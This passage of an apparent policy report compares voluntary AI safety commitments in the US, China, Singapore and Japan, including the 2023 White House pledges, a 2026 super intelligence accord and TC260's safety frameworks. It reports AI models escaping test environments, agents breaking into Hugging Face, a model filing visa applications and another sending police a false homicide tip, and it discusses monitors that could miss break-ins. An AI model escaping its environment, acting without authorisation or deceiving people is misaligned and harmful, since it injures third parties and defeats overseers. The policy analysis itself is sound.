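| 6. Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations and safety tests for significant new models | Companies may withhold details that would be irresponsible to publish |
| 7. Research | Study bias, privacy and other risks to society | No targets |
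| 8. Society's challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change | Not a safety duty |

None of the eight pledges requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in safety tests. A developer could find that its model helps people make a chemical weapon, mention the result in a report and release the model anyway. Companies first promised to stop in such a case ten months later, in Seoul.

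The pledges were also narrow in scope. Those that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2 among the models at that frontier. These pledges therefore exempted every model already on the market and any new model that only matched GPT-4. A developer that stayed behind the frontier could have kept releasing models for years without these pledges applying to any of them.

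When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the measure to each company's own most advanced model, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). This brought in companies behind the frontier, though a company could still release a slightly weaker version of its best model without testing it.

The companies intend their pledges to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The Biden administration called the pledges a first step towards binding obligations, but Congress has not passed a law to replace them. The pledges stayed in place when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so on paper they still apply. It is unclear whether a state law would end them.

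### Did the companies keep the 2023 pledges?

Wang and colleagues published the first comprehensive study of this question in August 2025. They divided the eight pledges into 30 indicators, drawn from their wording, and scored all 16 companies yes or no on each. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company earned a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count.

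The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had joined only about five months before the cut-off date. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight companies that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges fitted the original signatories' business practices better. If so, these companies earned part of their high scores for things they would have done anyway, which in Raustiala's terms is compliance without effectiveness.

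Companies scored lowest on the pledge to protect model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The study's abstract gives an average of 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The lower figure must be closer to the truth, because no company scored above two-thirds, and even if the other five had all scored two-thirds, the average would be only 21 percent. Companies also scored low on the pledge on reports from outsiders, at 34 percent, which is odd because a bounty for such reports only works if people know about it.

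The best result, 92 percent for marking AI-generated content, is somewhat inflated. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and most of these received a full score because they had no such content to mark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent, which is still high.

Some pledges were so vague that the scores mean little. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, so Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They question whether pledges this general are meaningful.

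A larger limitation is that the study covers only what companies made public, and they had promised to publish information only in the sixth pledge. A company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe the protections in detail, so the public cannot tell from a zero for security whether the weights would be easy to steal. Some disclosure is possible, though, since each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company.

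This excuse does not work for the sixth pledge, which was a promise to publish, so a company broke it by staying silent. Even OpenAI, the best performer, apparently fell short here, since two of the five points it missed were for reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges, because the White House created no way to monitor them. They recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them and match each company's role, since some of the 16 signatories hardly develop models. They also suggest that companies report publicly on their progress, for example after six months.

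### Government review before release

The second Trump administration at first preferred to remove rules on AI. It became more cautious in 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. Anthropic initially refused to release the model to the public, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the original proposal was 90 days and that the White House postponed the signing over concerns that the order could harm American competitiveness.

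McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes how the review should work. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for developers. Because the threshold concerns cyber capabilities, a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon may not reach it.

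Developers keep the legal right to release their models. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences, preclearance or permits. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

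The public knows little about the framework. An official announced on 3 August that it was complete, and more than ten companies discussed it at the White House the next day. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, found that officials shared the details only with the companies at the meeting. The review leaves out open-weight models, which the public can download. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the text.

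Under the American framework, government experts can examine the model itself, but outsiders cannot see what standard the experts apply or find out whether a developer that skipped the review had ignored a request. The Hiroshima reports have almost the opposite weakness, since anyone can read them but nobody verifies them.

The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users had got around their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both offline for more than two weeks. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners. In 高's report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls this a system of "soft compliance" because a company cannot realistically refuse once the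 White House considers its model a national security risk.

A developer that expects such an order has a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. But officials have discretion over these orders, and the developer can't know in advance what will satisfy them. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint in a letter asking the White House for its criteria and for clear rules instead of changing instructions.

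### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The White House's December statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the 2023 pledges but did not sign the accord.

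"Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, so the accord is not only about machines that outperform humans. The accord followed several incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The accord makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and for earning the trust of its customers and the public. This clearly assigns responsibility by role, placing the whole safety duty on the developer and none on deployers or the government. The words "its own technology" leave a gap, because some harm arises only when products from different companies interact.

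Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or otherwise access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
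3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

If a model under test finds a way onto the internet and logs in to another firm's server, the controls should detect it. If they fail, the internal team or the auditor should find out why, and the board committee should make sure that managers act. The third layer goes further than the Seoul commitments, which did not require outside evaluation.

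The second and third layers share a weakness. They test whether the controls are "operating as intended", but a company could design an alarm that goes off only after a model has tried to enter ten outside systems. The internal team and the auditor could truthfully report that the alarm works as intended, even though it would miss nine attempted break-ins. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could eventually rule out such a design, but the accord itself sets no minimum.

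The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the four layers whether or not a law required them. In 2023, by contrast, the White House had stated that managing the risks of AI "will require new laws". The signatories' "may" allowed different readings. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treats it as already a success, with the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

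### What the accord left out

The accord has no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to give up a model that is too dangerous. A company has to fix the problems it finds but can keep the model on the market while doing so.

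The accord also does not require companies to publish anything. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which can demand explanations from managers and may be able to get them replaced. This makes managers accountable, but only inside the company. Customers, regulators and the people a model might harm have no right to see the findings. The 2023 pledges help a little, because five of the six companies, all except xAI, promised in them to publish the safety tests they carry out on significant new models. That promise does not clearly cover an auditor's report on a company's controls.

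Fourth, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out its most dangerous model, and still claim to have had an independent assessment. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and an independent check on the quality of audits.

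Desai has a commercial interest in such rules. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, and strict requirements for auditors would bring it customers and could keep out competitors. Her description of the gap is accurate, as anyone can confirm by reading the accord, but her remedies need more scrutiny, particularly accreditation, which she recommends "where appropriate". An accredited audit firm may be good at checking records but know little about how a model could deceive its testers, while a small research group may have the opposite strengths. Desai accepts that an assessment needs both kinds of expertise.

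### October 2026: reporting becomes "not optional"

Soon after the signing, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first case came within days, when Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Separately, an Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide.

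The task force's leaders replied that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents" and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the requirement applies to all AI companies, whether or not they signed the accord. The task force linked the requirement to the accord, which it described as a memorandum of understanding. However, none of the four layers involves telling the government about incidents, and the task force specified no penalty. It seems to have announced a new duty worded like a law without identifying a law behind it.

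Companies may comply anyway, just as they may submit models for review, because the government has power over them. The Commerce Department had shown in June that the government could force a model offline, and Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to give the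 government early warning of breaches and similar problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

### The deadlines of December 2026

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the four layers. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the individual commitments:

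| Deadline | What each company should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit has to be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for internal controls | Which "critical areas" the controls have to cover |
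| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether anyone outside learns the result |

The dates make the accord more precise. A company that has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day will have missed a deadline it agreed to, whereas under the September text it could have kept saying it was working on it. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the White House has set no penalty for missing any of the dates. The definition of the "critical areas" was also incomplete, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Semafor.

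Under the deadlines, companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to measure the controls against. The board committee may then meet before the auditor has found anything. The first review of compliance could therefore consist mainly of confirming that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards. That would be a reasonable start if another review followed, but the companies have not set a date for one.

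### The case for and against the accord

Supporters can point first to speed. The six companies should have at least started all four layers within about four months of signing. Congress, by comparison, is deadlocked on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

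Another argument for letting companies police themselves is that outsiders lack the expertise. Trump told reporters that the models are "very complex" and that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into" them. Developers do know their models best, and a regulator starting from nothing would need time to catch up. But if outsiders could not understand the models, the accord's external auditors would be of little use. The models' complexity is a better reason to give auditors good access than to rely on self-policing.

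The accord could also make it easier to write and pass a law. Once several companies have run these controls for a year, legislators will have a better idea of what works and what it costs, and companies that already meet the requirements will have less reason to oppose them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but acknowledges that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

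Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when doing so costs them money. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of the developers' decisions. The accord addresses none of these. It might delay a federal law, since Trump opposes one and can now point to the accord as an alternative.

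A *New York Times* report published on the day of the signing supports the critics. As Basu summarises it, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, people at the company saw the danger, but nobody had both the authority and the will to make executives listen. The accord's board committee is meant to fill that role, but it can only do so if the warnings reach it and its members are willing to delay a product. An auditor required to publish its findings, or send them to a regulator, would put more pressure on executives than one who reports only to the board.

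## China: ethical norms and safety frameworks alongside binding rules

The Chinese government has also asked AI companies for promises and published advice on safety, but it has more binding AI rules than the American federal government does. The same body is sometimes involved in both the voluntary texts and the binding rules. A voluntary text may describe what the regulator will require a year later.

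| Text | Who issued it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles (2019), Ethical Norms (2021) | An expert committee set up by the science ministry | Ethical guidance |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | TC260, a national standards committee | Technical document |
| AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Companies in the AI Industry Alliance | Pledge |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023), Action Plan (2025) | The Chinese government | Proposals to other states |

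TC260 matters most for safety. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe it as China's most influential AI standards body. It sits under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. When TC260 released the third version of its Framework in September 2026, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported that "the Chinese government" had issued it. That attribution is legally imprecise, but companies may well also see the Framework as coming from the government.

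### The 2019 principles and the 2021 norms

The Governance Principles consist of eight short paragraphs. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the paragraph on shared responsibility states that developers, users and other interested parties should have a strong sense of social responsibility and follow laws, ethics and standards. The committee also called for an accountability mechanism to clarify the responsibilities of "developers, users, beneficiaries, etc.", but did not itself specify who is responsible for what. The mention of beneficiaries is unusual, since the term could include an investor who profits from a system without building or using it.

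The Ethical Norms of September 2021 go further. They apply to people and organisations engaged in four kinds of activity, each with its own chapter in the English copy, AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

| Activity | What it covers | Main safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Policy, standards, funding, inspection | Monitor and assess risks, set up early warning, define the limits of one's own powers |
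| Research and development | Research, technology and product development | Refuse unethical projects, improve data, gradually make systems auditable and traceable |
| Supply | Production, operation, sale | Sell nothing below quality standards, explain limitations, monitor systems, prepare for emergencies and compensation |
| Use | Purchase, consumption, operation | Evaluate products beforehand, avoid misuse, report safety flaws |

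Suppliers have the most concrete duties. They should be ready to help others intervene in a system to limit losses, whereas the OECD's principle 1.4 does not assign this task to anyone. Users should report gaps in the law as well as flaws in the product. Buying counts as use, so the same chapter covers a hospital with a program that reads X-rays and a teenager with a chatbot, although the hospital can do far more about a faulty system.

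China's ethical norms state that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and that humans remain responsible for what it does. The two English translations differ on the kind of responsibility. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) calls humans the "ultimately responsible entities", while AGORA's copy calls them "ultimate liable subjects". The Chinese word, *zeren*, can mean responsibility or liability, but "responsible" is the safer reading in a non-binding text. UNESCO adopted a similar rule two months later, and it also doesn't specify which person is responsible when several are involved.

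Some of the Norms' wording is as strict as a statute's. For example, they "strictly forbid" users to endanger national security or public safety. But CSET notes that they contain no enforcement procedure or punishments, and much of what they forbid was already illegal. Their last chapter invites government departments, companies and universities to write their own more specific rules.

### What the Safety Framework asked of each actor

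TC260 published the first version of its Framework on 9 September 2024. It sorted risks into two classes. Inherent risks, such as biased data, stolen models or invented answers, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from its use and range from leaked business secrets to help with biological weapons. The list also reflects the government's politics, as it includes other countries' export restrictions on chips and threats to "ideological security".

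A table at the end of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) pairs each risk with technical measures and with measures for government and industry. The government and industry measures include labelling AI-generated content, sharing information about incidents, handling complaints from the public and registering AI systems above a level of computing and reasoning capacity that TC260 did not specify.

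The Framework then gave separate guidance to four groups. Its "service providers" and "users in key areas" are both deployers in the sense used here. In the case of the X-ray program that misses tumours in images from an old machine, the guidance might work like this:

| Group | Selected guidance | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and algorithm developers | Test regularly in varied scenarios, write detailed reports, explain what a product should not be used for | The developer warns that its model reads grainy images badly |
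| Service providers | Publish limitations, check developers' responsibility statements, report incidents to the authorities | The software firm passes on the warning and reports the missed tumours |
| Users in key areas, such as health care | Assess risks in the intended setting, audit the system, be able to return to manual methods | The hospital tries the program on its old machine and keeps doctors who can work without it |
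| General users | Read the terms, choose reputable providers, protect personal data | A patient checks what a health chatbot is for before relying on it |

The guidance divides responsibility much more clearly than the OECD does. Service providers should be able to trace responsibility back through every AI model that a product uses, which directly addresses the problem of many hands. The hospital also has its own duty to assess the setting, so it could not just wait for the software firm to raise the matter. The guidance is still imprecise in places. For instance, providers should report incidents "promptly", but no deadline is given in hours or days.

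The first version was weakest on loss of control. TC260 warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize power from humans. The only technical measure its table listed for this danger was efficient emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors. That measure might not cover a model that escaped from a developer's own computers, because the model would not clearly belong to a key sector.

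### Loss of control in versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0, from September 2025, was more specific. Sheehan and Singer describe a new appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control and calls for a control system "at critical stages" so that humans keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the Framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

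TC260 also discussed open-weight models, which many Chinese developers release. It warned that criminals could use them to train malicious models and that one model's flaws could spread to everything built on it. It proposed only to strengthen the assessment of such flaws, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. An emergency switch would not help with downloaded copies either.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes two other changes that affected the whole document: a third class of risks, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, and five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is.

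TC260 also reorganized its guidance by life-cycle stage instead of by actor. SESEC sees this as a way to leave fewer gaps. It probably does, but it also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for what. A hospital could look up "users in key areas" in the first version, but in the second it has to work out which stages it takes part in and which measures in those stages apply to it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the arrangement by stage and adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. In the preface, the committee says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control.

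State media presented version 3.0 as allocating responsibility more clearly. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the government supervises and companies bear the main responsibility, from a product's design to its withdrawal. An expert from a CAC-linked research institute described three layers of checking: the company's own assessment, verification by a third party, and spot checks by regulators. The White House accord has no spot checks by regulators, and China's system for them is not yet complete. A CAC official acknowledged in the same report that regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards was still lacking.

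### The companies' safety commitments

The AI Industry Alliance is a group of Chinese companies and research bodies led by an institute of the industry ministry. In 2019 it drafted a self-discipline pledge, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders as a plan for an "orderly development environment". In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments.

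The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open about their models and do research on frontier safety. Most of these promises resemble the American pledges of 2023. None of the six obliges a company to set a risk threshold or to give up a model that crosses it. Zhipu had already gone further by signing the Seoul commitments.

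There is little public evidence of compliance. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that Alibaba published an account of its alignment measures, red-teaming and content screening. The account fits the promises on testing and openness, but it is the company's own description. Zhipu is absent from METR's count of published Seoul frameworks. Those frameworks concern a separate pledge, but the absence gives some reason to doubt how firmly Zhipu treats such promises.

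Chinese companies have to submit assessments of many AI services to the authorities but mostly do not publish them. A regulator could therefore learn from these assessments whether a company tests its models, while a foreign researcher could not.

### How voluntary advice becomes a requirement

Under rules in force since March 2022, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to file details of its algorithm, with a self-assessment, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The generative AI rules of August 2023 add a security assessment for such services and make the provider responsible for the content its chatbot produces. In practice, the company needs the regulator's acceptance before it can launch.

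These rules do not define a safe chatbot in detail, and TC260 filled the gap in February 2024 with a technical document. It called for a set of at least 2,000 test questions and for acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a random sample. Much like a supervisor's "should" to a bank, this guidance from a standards committee was formally non-binding but risky to ignore. It set out how to do the assessment that the law required, so a company that did not follow it risked being unable to launch.

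The Safety Framework can become binding in the same way. Four months after releasing version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer report that standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect, and that TC260 began recruiting drafters for a standard on grading risks ten days after version 2.0 appeared. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does with its own voluntary risk framework.

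The CAC published draft labelling rules within a week of the first Framework, so TC260 may have been describing what its parent regulator had already decided to do. The Framework gives companies early notice either way, but this possibility makes the labelling example weaker evidence that voluntary advice causes binding rules.

Ethics review developed more slowly. The 2021 Ethical Norms included a request that researchers strengthen it. Trial measures in force since December 2023 require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up review committees. Outside experts must also re-examine some projects, such as those involving highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports further ethics review regulations specifically for AI.

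The same update reports that new binding rules on AI companions ban virtual partners for minors. According to a University of Cologne blog, companion services must undergo a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, or when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These triggers are far more precise than anything in the Ethical Norms.

What "voluntary" means therefore depends on the subject. Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far. TC260's advice on that subject can be close to an order, while its advice on circuit breakers and biological weapons has less legal backing. The generative AI rules also apply only to services for the public, so they do not cover a powerful model that a developer uses only internally. The Framework may be the most detailed safety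 text for such a model, and the developer could ignore it at less risk.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* offers another view of the CAC's preference for frameworks. It argues that the CAC became more cautious about new binding law after the generative AI rules, and that annual updates let it keep its influence without such law. On this reading, some of the advice may remain non-binding for years. The companion rules show that the CAC is still willing to issue binding requirements, at least where children are involved.

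Courts could also use these texts. In an opinion covered by Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to harm from generative AI software, so a victim has to show that the provider was at fault as well as that harm occurred. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe compared with its user. A judge deciding what a careful provider would have done might look at TC260's guidance, although the opinion's fault rule does not make that guidance binding.

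### A general AI law is still to come

China has no single national law on AI. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that the government would speed up a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). It would also speed up laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and establish safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle. The announcement included no dates. In March the justice minister had promised only faster research on AI legislation, so the new wording is a small step forward.

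Legal scholars at several universities have already written model laws. They include a group at Nanjing University and one at Zhejiang University, whose proposal appeared in October 2026. Concordia AI reports that an expert draft from 2025 added protection for whistleblowers. These drafts have no official standing, and the government could take as much or as little from them as it likes, but they show that a Chinese law could contain duties that the Framework lacks.

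### What China asks of other states

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report by CAICT, the institute that leads the industry alliance, summarises the Initiative's safety message as preventing risks and making AI more secure, reliable, controllable and fair. Under the Initiative, states should set up testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and developers should keep AI under human control. Governments should not use AI to interfere in other countries' affairs or form exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. The Initiative also supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations.

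China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI through infrastructure, data, training and open-source cooperation. The point on safety calls for timely risk assessments, shared information about threats, emergency response and a widely accepted safety framework. The plan also recommends that public bodies regularly assess the AI systems they use. States don't have to sign the plan or report on whether they follow it, and it sets no limit on what developers may release.

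TC260 wrote the first Safety Framework partly to implement the Initiative and published it in both Chinese and English, but Sheehan and Singer think it is mainly for readers in China. They point out that version 2.0 came out at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting where China presented a vaguer plan for cooperation on AI.

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi and a vice foreign minister repeated the proposal in late 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that its details were still sparse at that time.

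## Singapore and Japan: duties divided along the supply chain

TC260 organized its first Safety Framework by actor but later dropped that structure, while Singapore and Japan still divide duties this way. Both governments rely mainly on voluntary guidance for businesses, with separate tasks for the company that builds a model, the company that turns it into a product and the company that uses the product. The OECD's term "AI actor" covers all three without separating them.

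### From traditional to generative AI in Singapore

Most of Singapore's guidance comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an agency that both regulates and promotes the country's digital industries. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* traces this guidance to the Model AI Governance Framework of 2019, which the government updated in 2020. That framework was mainly for organisations that deploy what lawyers now call traditional AI, such as programs that score loan applications. It covered their internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, data and model management, and communication with customers.

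A company had to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm when deciding how closely people should supervise a system. A shop could let a program recommend shoes unsupervised, while a hospital would want a doctor to approve each diagnosis.

This worked for a company that controlled its own system. With generative AI, most companies build on a model that somebody else trained and that they cannot inspect or repair. In May 2024 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA had set up to develop testing tools, published a separate framework for generative AI. The framework has nine parts, including accountability, incident reporting, testing and security.

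### The comparison with cloud computing

The part on accountability uses an idea from cloud computing, in which companies rent computers and software over the internet. A cloud provider typically protects the buildings, machines and network, and the customer protects its passwords, data and applications. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare server has to install security updates itself, but one that rents a finished email program can leave them to the provider. Cloud companies publish these divisions, so after a break-in both sides can look up who was responsible for preventing it.

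The 2024 framework proposes dividing duties for generative AI similarly, by how much control each party has. The model developer controls the training, so it should train the model to behave safely, test it, and disclose its limitations and test results in a standard form, like a food label. The application deployer controls the product, so it should add filters, test the product in its intended setting and take models only from reputable sources. Users control little beyond what they type and what they do with the answer, and the framework mostly treats them as people to protect.

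This is similar to allocation by ability to act, but the division is agreed in advance, which reduces the need to judge each case afterwards. The comparison works better for security than for a model's behaviour. A server either has the latest update or doesn't, but if a chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the cause may be the model, the deployer's instructions or a combination that neither company tested.

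Singapore also left the division of responsibility to others. The framework suggests that model developers lead this work because they know their models best. They probably do, but they also have the most to gain from a division that leaves the difficult cases to their customers. For harm that occurs anyway, the framework discusses insurance, updated liability laws and promises by developers to cover certain claims against their customers, such as copyright claims.

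### AI Verify and the ASEAN guides

IMDA designed AI Verify, a free testing toolkit, so that companies could show others how their AI systems perform. It released a pilot version in May 2022 and made the code public in June 2023. The toolkit combines software tests with a checklist:

- The software tests measure whether a model treats groups of people differently, how far its results can be explained, and how well it copes with altered inputs.
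- The checklist covers 11 principles, including safety, accountability and human oversight, and the company documents what it has done about each.

A company can run AI Verify on its own computers and show the resulting report to customers without handing over its model. But the toolkit has no pass mark, so a bank that found its loan program less accurate for older applicants would have to decide for itself whether the difference was acceptable. Like the Hiroshima reports, the checklist depends on the company's own account, but the software tests produce figures that an outsider with access could try to reproduce.

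The original software tests covered models that classify or predict, not chatbots. In 2024, IMDA released another tool, Project Moonshot, for language models. In January 2026, SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore launches governance framework for agentic AI* described a later starter kit for testing applications built on such models and reported that guidelines for testing agents were being prepared.

Ten companies, including DBS Bank, Standard Chartered, Singapore Airlines, Google and Microsoft, tried the pilot version of AI Verify or commented on it. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Results from outside testers are more credible than a company's own checklist. But Singapore does not require companies to run the toolkit or publish the results, so these examples do not show how common such testing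 is.

Singapore's approach has spread to its neighbours through ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics of February 2024 adopted the four areas of Singapore's 2020 framework, including its method for choosing the level of human involvement. An expanded guide on generative AI followed in January 2025 and used the same nine parts as Singapore's 2024 framework. The guides set out the same tasks for companies across the region, but they are voluntary, and ASEAN did not provide a regional body to check whether companies carry them out.

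### Who answers for an AI agent

In January 2026 Singapore published a framework for AI agents, which can send emails, change databases and make payments as well as produce text. The launch statement from the digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), names unauthorised actions as one of the new risks. The framework, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

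IMDA's main rule is that these organisations, and the people who oversee the agents, "remain accountable for the agents' behaviours and actions". IMDA names the deployer, whereas UNESCO left open which person or organisation should be accountable. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* goes further and describes organisations as "legally accountable", while noting that compliance with the framework is voluntary. Any legal duty must therefore come from law outside the framework, such as contract law.

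IMDA also suggests, as an illustration, how a deploying organisation could divide the work. Senior managers decide what agents may do and which data they may use. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and cybersecurity teams look for ways to attack them. Employees who use the agents follow the rules and report faults. This division makes it harder for a board to treat an agent's conduct as the engineers' responsibility.

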